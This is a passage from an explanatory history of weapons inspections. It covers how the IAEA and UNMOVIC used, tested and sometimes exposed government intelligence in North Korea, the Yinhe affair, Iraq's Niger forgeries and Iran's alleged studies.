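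### The Board and the special inspection

Blix had hoped to avoid a formal demand. In Vienna at the end of November he asked Choi Hak Gun, North Korea's minister of atomic energy, for an informal visit with sampling, under a standing invitation to see any site. The North Koreans did not refuse, but they replied that taking samples would not be "normal" on such a visit, and no invitation followed. In January the sixth inspection team spent nearly two weeks in discussions and came home without an explanation or access.

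On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection, which goes beyond routine inspections and may extend to undeclared places. The IAEA had never demanded one at an undeclared site. Demetrius explained that people had been reluctant to use the power because it implied that the state was under suspicion. Blix sent a list of the main inconsistencies with the request and specified both sites, so North Korea knew what the IAEA's measurements had shown and where the agency wanted to go.

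The IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees its work, met on 22 February. In closed session, the secretariat explained the contradictions and showed the satellite pictures. According to Demetrius, the Board was used to hearing and discussing statements, but this time it had to sit and watch. He said it "was enough" to see pictures of a waste site, then earth and grass over it, then trees.

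The closed meeting protected North Korean information as well as American secrets. Article 5 of the safeguards agreement barred the IAEA from sharing what it learned in North Korea with anyone except the Board and staff who needed it. Choi complained in March that the agency had already told some member states about the inconsistencies without his government's consent. Washington could probably accept disclosing satellite pictures because they did not expose any informants.

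On 25 February the Board called on North Korea, without taking a vote, to admit the inspectors. It declared access to the two sites "essential and urgent" so that it could demand access without waiting for arbitration. Under Article 22 of the agreement, either side could take a dispute to an arbitral tribunal, which could have lasted for months. Article 18 allowed the Board to demand action without delay, even during an arbitration, if it found the action essential and urgent.

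### Refusal and withdrawal

On 10 March Choi replied that his government could not yet consider receiving inspectors. The United States and South Korea had resumed a large joint military exercise, Team Spirit, and North Korea had declared a "state of semi-war". On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT.

North Korea's statement, which the IAEA attached to the Director General's report, dismissed the evidence as "intelligence information" that the United States had fabricated. It also argued that the United States was effectively at war with North Korea, so accepting an international inspection based on American information would "legitimize the espionage acts" of an enemy, which would then ask for access to more military sites. The charge of fabrication is weak because it does not explain the samples. The fear for other military sites is harder to dismiss, because American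 intelligence services later used UNSCOM to eavesdrop on the Iraqi army. Blix replied that the presence of soldiers could not exempt a site from inspection when the IAEA had evidence of nuclear work there. He offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets, provided that the inspectors could still take samples. North Korea never took up the offer.

On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. The Board based this finding on North Korea's refusal to allow access, which left the IAEA unable to verify that no nuclear material had been diverted to weapons. It did not find that North Korea had hidden plutonium or that the two sites contained waste, so the finding would have been correct even if the pictures had been misleading.

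Leaving the NPT takes three months. WISE, an anti-nuclear campaign group, recorded that North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect. But by December, according to the IAEA, inspectors had not inspected anything in North Korea since September, and their knowledge of even the declared installations was deteriorating. An agreement with the United States in 1994 ended the immediate crisis but did not give inspectors access to the two sites. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General* (2002), the agency still could not verify that the 1992 declaration was complete.

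The intelligence got the IAEA to act, and the case is often taken as an intelligence success. But nobody has tested what the pictures seemed to show, because the inspectors never dug at Yongbyon, though they had very strong grounds for doing so. In Iraq, by contrast, inspectors had photographed the lorries carrying the calutron parts.

### The Yinhe

That summer the United States accused China of shipping ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. No inspectorate existed to investigate, because the Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments had begun to sign in January, would not take effect until 1997.

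The Yinhe, a Chinese container ship, had left China in mid-July. American officials claimed that it carried thiodiglycol, used to make mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, an ingredient of nerve agents. One intelligence official told reporters that "tens of tons" were bound for Iran's chemical weapons plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemicals on Chinese Ship Usable for Arms, U.S. Says* (1993). In The Independent's *US cargo threat*, the secretary of state, Warren Christopher, claimed "reliable information that there are chemical weapons on board", although his government was accusing China of shipping only the raw materials.

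van Heijst (2018), in *Spy vs Spy*, published part of an interview with John Tkacik, who had been the lead China analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau. His colleagues had thought the information "solid gold". They also wondered whether China was setting them up. The CIA worried that if Washington told the Chinese, they would find a way to get rid of the evidence. American diplomats therefore began by asking the Chinese foreign ministry a general question, whether Chinese law allowed the export of such a chemical. The ministry replied that it did not. The ambassador was to name the ship only when it had left Chinese ports.

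Tkacik said in a 2001 interview that customs officers in Singapore found the suspect container on the ship's cargo list, but the containers stood so close together in the hold that nobody could open its doors. The officers shone torches into the gap and gave up. He said American military attachés in Jakarta watched the ship for its entire 12 hours in port. His dates are unreliable. He put the ship in Jakarta in late August, but newspapers had reported it in Iranian waters more than two weeks earlier.

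The United States first tried quietly to persuade China to call the ship home. In early August China made the dispute public and accused the United States of bullying. American warships and aircraft were now following the Yinhe around the Gulf, and American diplomats spent days looking for a government that would let it dock for a search. Tkacik remembered China refusing any inspection until late in the affair. But *Chinese Ship Stopped by U.S* (1993), an Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times, says a Chinese assistant foreign minister proposed a joint inspection at the first port where the ship unloaded. That offer seems to have received less attention than it deserved, since a government that knows its ship is carrying tens of tons of contraband does not usually offer to open the containers in front of its accuser.

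The search began on 28 August at Dammam in Saudi Arabia. Saudi officials led it, and Chinese and American officials took part. Tkacik recalled that the Americans went straight to the container they wanted, which held "toys, ballpoint pens, and a lot of anodyne stuff". The teams then searched all the others, more than 600 of them. They found some chemicals, according to sources in the Roanoke Times, but not the consignment that American intelligence had described.

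On 4 September the State Department admitted that the search had "revealed no evidence of these chemicals". Its spokesman, Mike McCurry, called the inconvenience to China and Saudi Arabia "unfortunate" but did not apologise. He maintained that the original information had come from "a number of credible sources", which he did not identify. The Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says* reported that some officials still privately believed that the chemicals had left China on the ship and that the crew had unloaded or dumped them on the way. One official said that nobody can track a ship minute by minute.

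Dumping is possible but hard to believe. If Tkacik was right about Singapore, the crew would have had to empty a container whose doors they could not open at sea, with the US Navy nearby. Hua Di, a former engineer in China's missile programme who had moved to Stanford, offered a likelier explanation. According to the Stanford University News Service, Hua learned from contacts in China that the chemicals were on the original loading list but that Chinese customs had stopped their export. The Chinese government had found out about the chemicals by intercepting an American agent's report to Washington.

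Hua's contacts were anonymous, and he portrays Beijing flatteringly, as a law-abiding government that had known nothing. But his account fits the rest of the evidence well, since it explains an entry on the cargo list, American confidence, China's willingness to have the ship searched and a container full of toys. If it is true, the American source had accurately reported a plan that somebody then cancelled. A genuine cargo list shows what a shipper intended to load, but the Americans treated it as proof of what was in the hold.

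Tkacik could never decide whether the incident was a trap or bad luck. James Lilley, a former American ambassador to China, was sure it was a trap. "We looked like a bunch of Keystone Kops," he said in the Wisconsin Project's *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran*. If Hua was right, China planned no trap and only had to keep quiet about what its customs officers had done.

### What the mistake cost

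China demanded a public apology and $13 million in damages, but it responded more effectively by attacking other American accusations. Washington had recently imposed trade sanctions on China for supposedly sending M-11 missile parts to Pakistan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*, Chinese officials and journalists deliberately described both charges in the same words. They argued that if American intelligence had been wrong about the ship, it could be wrong about the missiles.

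Strictly speaking, this does not follow, because the claim about the missiles may have rested on different sources. But Washington would not disclose the sources for either claim, so outsiders could judge them only by how often American intelligence proved right. When a government asks others to accept secret evidence on trust, a public mistake may lead them to doubt all its other secret evidence.

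Tkacik thought the damage lasted. He said that from then on, the Chinese answered American complaints about weapons exports by pointing to the Yinhe. Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, feared that the affair would make American officials "super-cautious". The Wisconsin Project, which tracks exports of weapons technology, later suggested that Washington might be reluctant to confront China without conclusive evidence. Gates still thought that a government serious about stopping such trade had to act on credible information and accept that it would sometimes fail. One serving official said he did not care whether the chemicals had been on the ship, because other countries would notice that the United States was prepared to act.

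Such searches continued after the Yinhe affair. Within months, officials in Saudi Arabia searched a German ship with cargo from China and this time found banned chemicals, possibly bound for Iraq, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Banned Chemicals Found on Ship With Cargo From China*. The Yinhe affair mainly damaged the credibility of American accusations against China, which were the ones Washington most needed others to believe.

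The IAEA had also followed up a false suspicion when its officials visited the non-nuclear site at Yongbyon on 11 September 1992. The mistake did the agency almost no harm, because nobody had announced that the site held nuclear waste or sent warships to surround it, and the officials could rule it out and move on. In the Yinhe case, Christopher had publicly stated what the ship was carrying before anyone had inspected it.

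### Four sets of rules

By the end of 1997 governments had agreed on four ways to start an inspection of a suspicious place. They differ in who makes the accusation, how much the accuser must reveal and what happens if the accusation is wrong.

The IAEA's model safeguards agreement of the early 1970s, INFCIRC/153, provides for **special inspections**. North Korea's agreement uses the same paragraph numbers. Under paragraph 73, the IAEA may make a special inspection if it considers the information provided by the state, including its explanations and the results of routine inspections, inadequate for the agency to do its job. Under paragraph 77, the two sides must consult at once, and the IAEA then obtains access to additional places "in agreement with" the state. If they disagree, the Board can intervene, as it did in 1993.

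These paragraphs neither forbid the IAEA to use a third party's information nor expressly allow it. The agency did not need express permission, because its legal ground was that North Korea's own information was inadequate, as the samples had shown. It used the pictures only to decide where to ask to go. A tip alone, without evidence contradicting the state's own information, would give the IAEA a much weaker claim under paragraph 73.

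**Complementary access** is a later and less accusatory power that the IAEA gained under the Additional Protocol of 1997, which grew out of experience in Iraq and North Korea. Under Article 4, the IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons. If it has a question or has found an inconsistency, it must usually give the state a chance to explain before asking for access. Under Article 5.c, it may ask to take environmental samples at any location it names in the country. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at a neighbouring location or by other means.

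The protocol would have been of limited help at Yongbyon. The IAEA could have asked to take soil from the buried site without announcing that North Korea's whole declaration was inadequate. North Korea could have refused because the site was military and offered a field next to it instead. A sample from the field might have revealed a buried tank, but only if the tank was leaking.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member government that accuses another can request a challenge inspection of any place under the other's jurisdiction or control. It must give the convention's inspectorate and its 41-member Executive Council all appropriate information behind its suspicion. The article does not exclude secret intelligence, but the accuser has to decide how much to hand over. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council (31 members) vote within 12 hours to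 stop it because they find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Afterwards the council considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, whether it should pay some of the cost.

Article IV of the **Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty** of 1996 lets any member request an on-site inspection to find out whether somebody has carried out a nuclear explosion. The member must base the request on data from the treaty's own monitoring stations, on technical information from national systems such as satellites and seismometers, or on both. Governments must gather their technical information consistently with international law, and a request cannot be based on an informant's report. The inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members approve it within 96 hours. If the council rejects a request as frivolous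 or abusive, it can charge the requesting state for the preparations, suspend its right to request inspections or suspend its right to sit on the council.

| | Special inspection (INFCIRC/153, paras 73 and 77) | Complementary access (Additional Protocol, Articles 4 and 5) | Challenge inspection (Chemical Weapons Convention, Article IX) | Test-ban inspection (Test-Ban Treaty, Article IV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
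| Who may ask | The IAEA | The IAEA | Any member state | Any member state |
| What the asker must show, and to whom | Why the state's information is inadequate, to the state and, in a dispute, the Board | Written reasons, to the state | All appropriate information behind the suspicion, to the inspectorate and its council | Monitoring data or national technical information, to the inspectorate and its council |
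| Does intelligence count? | No rule | No rule | Yes | Technical intelligence only |
| Vote | None to ask; the Board can demand access as essential and urgent | None | Three-quarters of the council can stop it | At least 30 of 51 members must approve it |
| Penalty for abuse | None | None | Possible share of the costs | Costs; loss of the right to ask or to sit on the council |
| Use | First request for an undeclared site in 1993, refused | Part of ordinary safeguards work | None in the first 14 years | None; treaty not in force |

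Governments that abstain make a challenge inspection harder to stop and a test-ban inspection harder to approve. Suppose that 25 members of a council support an inspection, ten oppose it and the rest abstain. A challenge inspection would go ahead, because stopping it takes 31 votes, but a test-ban inspection would fail, because approving it takes 30. An accuser that wants a test-ban inspection therefore has to win over undecided governments, and will feel more pressure to show them its intelligence.

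Only complementary access has become a normal part of inspectors' work. The IAEA makes the request, and the state does not have to treat it as an accusation. The challenge inspection was a stronger power on paper, but accusers held back from using it. The *Iran Chemical Overview* from NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and other weapons threats, notes that several Western governments accused Iran of keeping chemical weapons after it joined the convention in 1997, but none tried a challenge inspection. The test-ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and some, including the United States and China, have not.

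The Yinhe helps to explain the reluctance. A government that demands a challenge inspection has to make the accusation in its own name, and if the inspectors find no violation, everyone knows whose intelligence was wrong. A government that takes the same information to the IAEA can stay in the background, because the IAEA decides whether to ask for access and is responsible for the result. This makes governments more willing to share what they know. But a careless or dishonest supplier faces no penalty under the IAEA's rules, and the inspectors have to catch its mistakes before they act on them.

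## Iraq, 2002–2003: tips that failed and documents that were forged

In the winter of 2002–2003 inspectors had to check tips from governments that were preparing to invade Iraq. In December 1999 the Security Council had replaced UNSCOM, which the eavesdropping scandal had discredited, with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). France, Russia and China abstained from the vote, and Iraq kept the new inspectors out for almost three years.

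### UNMOVIC and the one-way rule

Hans Blix, who ran UNMOVIC, told Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2010) that the IAEA would never knowingly have tolerated inspectors who also served an intelligence agency, and that he was determined to have none at UNMOVIC. In Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix*, he explained that UNSCOM's inspectors had remained civil servants of their own countries and received only travel and daily expenses from the UN. UNMOVIC's inspectors worked under UN contracts. In *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations*, Blix (2003) reminded the Council that Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids such staff to seek or accept instructions from any government.

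Blix also changed the route into Iraq. UNSCOM's teams had stopped at an American base in Bahrain to be briefed on the way in and debriefed on the way out, but UNMOVIC's teams travelled through Cyprus. When Iraq objected to flights by the American U-2, Blix proposed adding French Mirages, a Russian aircraft and German drones. Iraq then dropped its objection. Blix thought Iraq found an international operation less humiliating than an American one.

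Governments could still get information from inside UNMOVIC. The Washington Institute noted that the Security Council had taken closer control of UNMOVIC than it ever had of UNSCOM. In March 2003 the British and American foreign ministers, Jack Straw and Colin Powell, obtained UNMOVIC's long working paper on unresolved questions before other Council members did. According to Blix, they got it from the British and American members of the college of commissioners, which advised him.

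Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, his successor at the IAEA, would gladly accept information from intelligence agencies, including sites to visit, but their rule was that "the traffic is one way". Without this rule, an agency that only wanted to know what was inside a building could report it as suspicious and wait for the inspectors to tell it what they found.

The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, called it shortsighted to cut off information going back to governments. Without feedback, an intelligence agency cannot tell a good source from a bad one. If it learns that one informant's sites keep turning out to be empty, it can discount him and send the inspectors better information. The institute also expected governments to share more if they could see inspectors using their information properly. It wanted a controlled exchange, which it distinguished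 from using inspectors to spy.

Rolf Ekeus, who had run UNSCOM for six years, agreed. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Iraq* (2002), he called feedback essential and proposed a separate, confidential dialogue with each government that supplied intelligence. More than 30 governments had given UNSCOM intelligence, but fewer than five did so regularly, so he had reason to keep those few satisfied. He also acknowledged that supporting governments were tempted to use UNSCOM's listening arrangements for "extracurricular" purposes.

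Feedback is more useful when it is detailed. Suppose an agency passes on ten sites, five from each of two informants, and the inspectors find something at four of them. The total alone would make both informants look mediocre, whereas site-by-site results might show that one was right four times out of five and the other was always wrong. But those results would also give the agency information about ten buildings in another country.

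Blix applied his rule loosely. He told the Iraq Inquiry that UNMOVIC had probably let suppliers know whether it had found what they described. A stricter chairman would have told them to wait for his report to the Security Council, but Blix thought some flexibility was reasonable. Telling a supplier only whether the inspectors found what it described gives it most of what the institute wanted, and reveals little about what else they saw.

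### A hundred tips

In November 2002 the Council adopted resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm, strengthened the inspectors' rights and asked governments to share what they knew with the inspectors. Inspections began on 27 November and ended in March 2003, just before the invasion. Iraq never refused access to a site. UNMOVIC told its Iraqi escorts when a team would set off but not where it was going, and Blix saw no convincing evidence that they had found out in advance.

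Governments provided little intelligence at first, and Blix asked Washington for more. By January he had no complaint about the number of suggested sites, only about what was in them. In March he told the Council that he would rather have twice as much high-quality information about sites than twice as many inspectors.

Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that UNMOVIC received about 100 tips and had time to follow up about 30. He said in 2003 that inspectors had found something in only three cases, none of which involved weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, chemical or biological weapons). Tips guided only a small part of UNMOVIC's work. It carried out more than 730 inspections at 411 sites, according to *Blix Says U.N. Weapons Inspections "Produced Little" Prior to War* (Aita, 2003).

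The best find was a stash of documents in a private home, mainly about enriching uranium with lasers. Blix attributed this find to a British tip, and thought that another British tip might have led to some illegally imported missile engines. The IAEA listed the three finds as the nuclear documents, some boosters and several empty warheads for chemical weapons. But Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that his inspectors had found the chemical munitions without a tip, at a site Iraq had declared. If he remembered correctly, tips led to only two of the three finds.

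British officials counted the successes differently. According to the Iraq Inquiry's report, they had used about 30 pieces of intelligence, from informants and satellite pictures, to suggest 19 sites. UNMOVIC visited seven of these and part of an eighth, and examined a ninth with ground-penetrating radar. Blix recalled British witnesses boasting of four hits out of ten, and replied that they should ask what the hits were. Both sides had a point. Finding papers in a scientist's house suggests that an informant knows something, which matters to the agency that runs him, but the papers were very little help to the Security Council in judging whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

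### Reading an empty site

When a tip leads inspectors to an empty building, they cannot tell from that alone whether the source was wrong, Iraq moved the item before they came, or Iraq had got rid of it years earlier.

Iraq had moved equipment before, including calutron parts by lorry in 1991. Blix accepted that a few hours' warning would let somebody hide documents or vials, but he did not think it was enough to remove a missile programme or a large stock of chemical weapons. When inspectors found the first 12 empty warheads in January 2003, he wondered whether they were part of a larger hidden stock or debris from weapons that Iraq had destroyed long before. As the inspectors found only more fragments, he came to think they were more likely debris.

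Some sources may have seen something real and misunderstood it. At several suggested sites the inspectors found conventional munitions, which Iraq was moving around the country. An informant who saw soldiers loading crates at night could have told the truth about the crates and guessed wrongly about their contents. Satellite analysts faced the same difficulty. On 5 February 2003 Powell showed the Council two satellite pictures of a munitions depot, with trucks that American analysts had identified as chemical decontamination equipment. Blix pointed out that Iraq had declared the depot and would have expected inspectors there. The pictures were taken several weeks apart, and the movement of munitions between them could have been routine.

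Other sources had reasons to lie. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that defectors hope for a reward and tend to say what they think their interrogators want to hear. The best-known case is an Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball. He said Iraq made germ weapons in laboratories on lorries, and he linked these to a site at Djerf al Naddaf, in southeast Baghdad. His account became a central part of Powell's presentation. An IAEA (2003) bulletin from the end of February recorded that UNMOVIC's biological inspectors had inspected a state seed company at the site.

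On 7 March Blix told the Council that his teams had looked for mobile plants at both declared and undeclared sites. They had seen food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and large containers of seed-processing equipment, but no evidence of banned activity. This could not disprove Curveball's story, because a mobile laboratory could have left before the inspectors arrived. Blix therefore wanted random road checks, with inspectors travelling by helicopter, but he ran out of time.

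Questioning Curveball himself would have been a better test. Ekeus had recommended that experienced inspectors interview defectors directly, since defectors are often vague about places and dates and an inspector who knows the country can catch their mistakes. UNMOVIC could inspect a seed company, but it had to rely on the agencies that handled Curveball to judge whether he was credible. In 2011 he publicly admitted that he had made the story up.

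The 30 failures together were more informative than any single empty site. If each tip had had an even chance of leading to a weapon of mass destruction, the chance of 30 failures in a row would have been about one in a billion. If each had had one chance in ten, it would still have been only about 4 per cent. The calculation assumes that the tips were independent, which they were not if one defector had named several sites. It does not cover sites that nobody had suggested, but it gives a strong reason to distrust the sources behind the tips.

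Blix came to this conclusion gradually. He told the BBC, in an interview quoted in PR Watch's *U.S. Blocks U.N. Weapons Inspectors*, that the poor results "shook me a bit". On 20 February 2003 he told Tony Blair, the British prime minister, that he still believed Iraq had prohibited items but that his faith in the intelligence had weakened. He asked whether it would not be paradoxical to invade with 250,000 men and find very little.

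Blix later argued that London and Washington should have realised from the visits that their sources were poor. Both governments had enough feedback to do so, since they knew which sites they had suggested, the inspectors published the names of the places they visited, and Blix reported the results to the Council. The institute assumed that governments would use such results to revise their assessments, but these two revised theirs far too little before the war.

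### The Niger papers

The IAEA, which again handled the nuclear inspections, could test one claim without visiting any suspicious building. The British government claimed in a September 2002 dossier that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, and on 19 December the US State Department accused Iraq of concealing efforts to get it from Niger. President Bush repeated the British claim in his State of the Union address in January 2003.

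The IAEA asked for the information behind such claims, and in February the United States gave it a set of documents. According to the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), a foreign government had supplied them to Washington. The documents described a plan, in place by early 2001, for Niger to ship several tons of "pure uranium" to Iraq. The Americans told the IAEA they had doubts about whether the documents were genuine.

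Voice of America reported that IAEA officials collected genuine letters from Niger's government and compared their format, contents and signatures with those of the suspect papers. They also discussed the allegation with Iraq and Niger. Iraq suggested that the story might have arisen from an official's visit to Niger in 1999.

The forger had made crude mistakes. Officials familiar with the papers told American reporters that one letter, dated October 2000, was on the letterhead of a military government of the 1980s and bore the signature of a man who had left office as foreign minister more than ten years earlier. Another letter carried a childlike imitation of the president's signature. An examiner could have identified the first letter as a forgery with little more than a list of Niger's governments and ministers.

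The IAEA could detect the forgery because it had copies of the documents. A summary or a retyped text would have left out the letterhead and signatures, which provided much of the evidence.

ElBaradei announced the result to the Security Council on 7 March 2003, at most five weeks after the IAEA received the papers. He said they were "not authentic" and that "these specific allegations are unfounded", according to Dawn's *ElBaradei debunks proof against Iraq as fake*. In a fuller quotation circulated by CASI, a British campaign against the sanctions, he also said that outside experts had agreed and that there was no indication that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990. On 11 March the CIA wrote that it did not dispute his conclusion about the papers. The invasion began on 19 March.

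American agencies had had copies of the forged papers since October 2002. The US Senate's intelligence committee found in 2004 that a State Department analyst had quickly become suspicious, partly because of an odd-looking stamp. Analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had not examined the papers carefully enough to notice the obvious problems, even after he warned them.

Britain's inquiry that year, the Butler Review, instead called London's claim well-founded. It found that the British government had not had the forged papers when it made its assessment and had relied on other intelligence. Outsiders could not check the review's conclusion, because it described that intelligence only in general terms.

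The Butler Review's logic was sound, whether or not its verdict was right. A forged letter is worthless as evidence of a deal, but it does not show that nobody sought one. Someone may forge papers about real talks to make money from a rumour or to fill a gap in the evidence. ElBaradei respected this distinction when he rejected the specific allegations that rested on the papers but said that the IAEA was still willing to examine fresh evidence. A government that wanted to keep pressing the accusation then had to produce new evidence.

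### What later searches found

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country with advantages UNMOVIC had lacked. It could question captured officials who no longer had to fear Saddam Hussein, and read the files his government had left behind. David Kay, the chief inspector from the car park in 1991, led the group first. Charles Duelfer, once UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, succeeded him and published the group's main report in 2004.

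The group found no stocks of weapons of mass destruction, and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. It also found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium from abroad after that year. This is evidence against the Niger allegation itself, which the forgery alone did not disprove. The group also examined two trailers that American officials had at first presented as mobile germ laboratories. It judged that Iraq had almost certainly built them to make hydrogen for weather balloons, as Iraqis had claimed, though Blix had found it puzzling in June 2003 that Iraq had never declared them.

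Iraq's own conduct had helped to sustain the suspicions. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that Saddam Hussein had ordered the weapons destroyed in 1991, but that Iraq had carried out much of the destruction without inviting inspectors, which broke the ceasefire terms. Inspectors then had to work from a material balance. They took what Iraq said it had made, subtracted what it said it had destroyed or used in its war with Iran, and asked what had happened to the rest. One Iraqi document left about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent unexplained.

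Blix had thought the Iraqis kept very good records, so he became suspicious when their figures did not add up. He later accepted that they had buried weapons in a hurry at the end of the Gulf War and had not recorded everything. He had always warned against assuming that missing records meant hidden weapons. In his last briefing to the Council, which UN News reported in *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003), he said that banned items might still exist but that it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion" that they did.

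Kay blamed the intelligence failure on a lack of human agents inside Iraq in the months before the war, and on pressure on analysts to draw conclusions from too little evidence. A former deputy head of the IAEA's team for Iraq disputed the first explanation in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*. He argued that governments had plenty of information from people in Iraq, including American nuclear experts among the inspectors, and had ignored it. He was defending his own profession, but the record supports him. By March 2003 the inspectors had visited the seed company, exposed the Niger papers as forgeries and reported that about 30 tips had led to no weapons of mass destruction.

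## Iran, 2004–2015: the alleged studies and the 2011 annex

The IAEA exposed the Niger papers as forgeries within weeks. It then spent ten years examining a much larger set of documents about Iran and never said outright whether they were genuine.

The "alleged studies documentation", as the IAEA called it, came to more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, presentation slides, videos and engineering drawings on three subjects. A member state brought it to the IAEA's attention in 2005, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), a report to the Board whose annex lays out the case against Iran.

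Some of the papers dealt with "green salt", or uranium tetrafluoride, an intermediate between uranium ore and the gas that centrifuges enrich. Chemists can also turn it into uranium metal. Other papers dealt with high explosives. An implosion bomb needs explosives to go off all around its core at almost the same instant, and Iran had supposedly developed detonators in 2002 and 2003 that could fire within a millionth of a second of each other. A substantial part of the collection concerned the Shahab 3 missile and its re-entry vehicle, the section that carries the warhead down through the atmosphere. Under the name Project 111, six groups of engineers had apparently studied how to fit a new, spherical payload into the vehicle and worked through at least 14 versions of the design.

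Each kind of work could have had an innocent purpose. Countries with civil nuclear programmes make green salt, the oil industry uses fast detonators in deep boreholes, and every missile carries a payload. The accusation therefore depended on the links between them. The IAEA read the papers as a plan to feed the green salt into a secret enrichment plant and turn the enriched uranium into metal for the new warhead. In May 2008 the IAEA could not yet demonstrate to Iran that the uranium work and the missile work were connected, but it later saw documents that linked them.

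The origin of the papers is unclear. American intelligence obtained them in 2004 from a publicly unidentified source, Common Dreams (2008) reported, mostly as electronic files allegedly stolen from an Iranian researcher's laptop. Muhammad Sahimi, an Iranian-American commentator, repeated a story that the laptop went to Turkey and from there to Western agencies. But the IAEA wrote in its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) that the material appeared to come from several sources over different periods. One person could have forged or doctored everything on a single laptop, but fooling several sources at different times would have been much harder. In the 2011 annex, the IAEA did not mention the laptop or name the government that had supplied its contents.

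### What Iran could see and what it could keep

Between February and May 2008 the IAEA shared the allegations with Iran and showed it electronic versions of the documents. On 14 May Iran answered with a 117-page assessment, in which it confirmed that some of the people, places and organisations in the documents were real but said the documents were forged and the data fabricated. The IAEA complained that Iran had focused on faults of form and format and said too little about the substance. Iran dismissed the material on the warhead's firing system as "an animation game".

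Iran's officials conceded that month that the underlying information, if true, described a nuclear weapons programme. Iran and the IAEA were now arguing mainly about whether the documents were genuine. The IAEA had asked experts from countries that had not supplied the information to help it work out what the new payload could be. They compared the design with biological, chemical and conventional warheads, among other possibilities, and ruled out every non-nuclear payload that would also need to burst in the air.

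Iran said that it could not prove forgery without copies. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, had some sympathy with this. In June 2008 he told the Board that the agency had received much of the material only in electronic form and was "unfortunately not authorized to provide copies to Iran" (*Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*, 2008). He asked for the release of papers that would not help anyone build a bomb, including those that supposedly linked the three subjects. In September 2009 he again called on the suppliers to let the agency share as much as possible with Iran (*Introductory Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*, 2009).

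Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia took Iran's side on this point and criticised the suppliers for not letting the IAEA hand over the documents, according to a leaked cable from the US Mission in Vienna, *cable 09UNVIEVIENNA293* (2009). Ali Asghar Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador to the agency, went further in a letter that Reuters reported in *Iran dismisses bomb studies intelligence as forged*, claiming that the United States had handed over no originals because it had no authenticated document. But another leaked cable from the mission, *cable 09UNVIEVIENNA282* (2009), records that Herman Nackaerts, a senior IAEA safeguards official, told diplomats Iran had seen enough, while repeating ElBaradei's appeal for new ways to share the material.

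Nackaerts and ElBaradei could both be right. An official who reads a report on a screen can say whether his country carried out the experiment it describes. To prove that somebody altered the report, he would want the file itself, so that he could check when and on what machine its author had saved it. Refusing copies also kept less secret than the supplier might have hoped, because showing Iran a report on a screen already revealed which one had leaked. But the supplier made that decision, and ElBaradei could only ask it in public to change its mind.

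In August 2008 the IAEA suggested ways to test the documents without relying on copies. It asked Iran to mark which parts were correct and which were false. It also asked for interviews with people named in the documents, original letters and contracts from the company Kimia Maadan, and visits to three civilian workshops where Project 111 had supposedly made parts. Iran provided none of this at the time. It objected that answering would expose its conventional weapons and missiles, and the IAEA offered to discuss how to protect them.

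Iran had reason to be careful. A marked-up copy would have told the United States which parts of its intelligence were right. Interviews would have identified the scientists who knew most, and in July 2011 an Iranian scientist, Dariush Rezaeinejad, whom Sahimi presumed to have worked on the detonators, was assassinated. But the workshops were civilian, so if the documents were forged, a visit would have been a low-risk way to discredit them. A forger who had invented a workshop, or described one he had never seen, would probably have made mistakes that an inspector could quickly spot.

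### How the IAEA weighed the evidence

Yukiya Amano succeeded ElBaradei in December 2009 and gave the Board the annex in November 2011. The IAEA explained in five paragraphs of the annex why it believed the information it had received.

Much of the reasoning concerns the papers' consistency. They were technically complex, fitted together and showed research advancing over time. They also included the routine correspondence expected in a real programme. The IAEA had studied the Project 111 reports at length and found that they agreed with each other and with other information. It considered so much detailed material "not likely to have been the result of forgery or fabrication".

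This is a strong argument against a forgery made from scratch. To invent 14 successive warhead designs, a forger would have to do much of the engineering himself, and he could make a mistake with every figure he carried from one report to the next. But suppose he stole 990 genuine pages about a conventional missile, read them carefully, and added ten pages that made the payload nuclear. A consistency check could easily miss the added pages.

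The IAEA therefore also went back to the supplier for several meetings, to ask what forensic tests the supplier had run on the documents and to find out more about the underlying sources. These were the right questions, but the IAEA did not publish the answers, so outsiders cannot judge how good they were.

The IAEA could compare the documents with information from more than ten member states, including records of purchases, payments and foreign travel, safety papers and descriptions of how to make certain explosive parts. A forger of the laptop files would have had no control over bank records or travellers' movements. Some technical details also matched. One member state described a large experiment in 2003 in which Iran had supposedly set off a hemispherical shell of explosive, using optical fibres and a high-speed camera to record whether it went off evenly. The dimensions were consistent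 with those of the payload in Project 111. This match is impressive only if the state had never seen the Project 111 papers, since it could otherwise have copied the dimensions from them.

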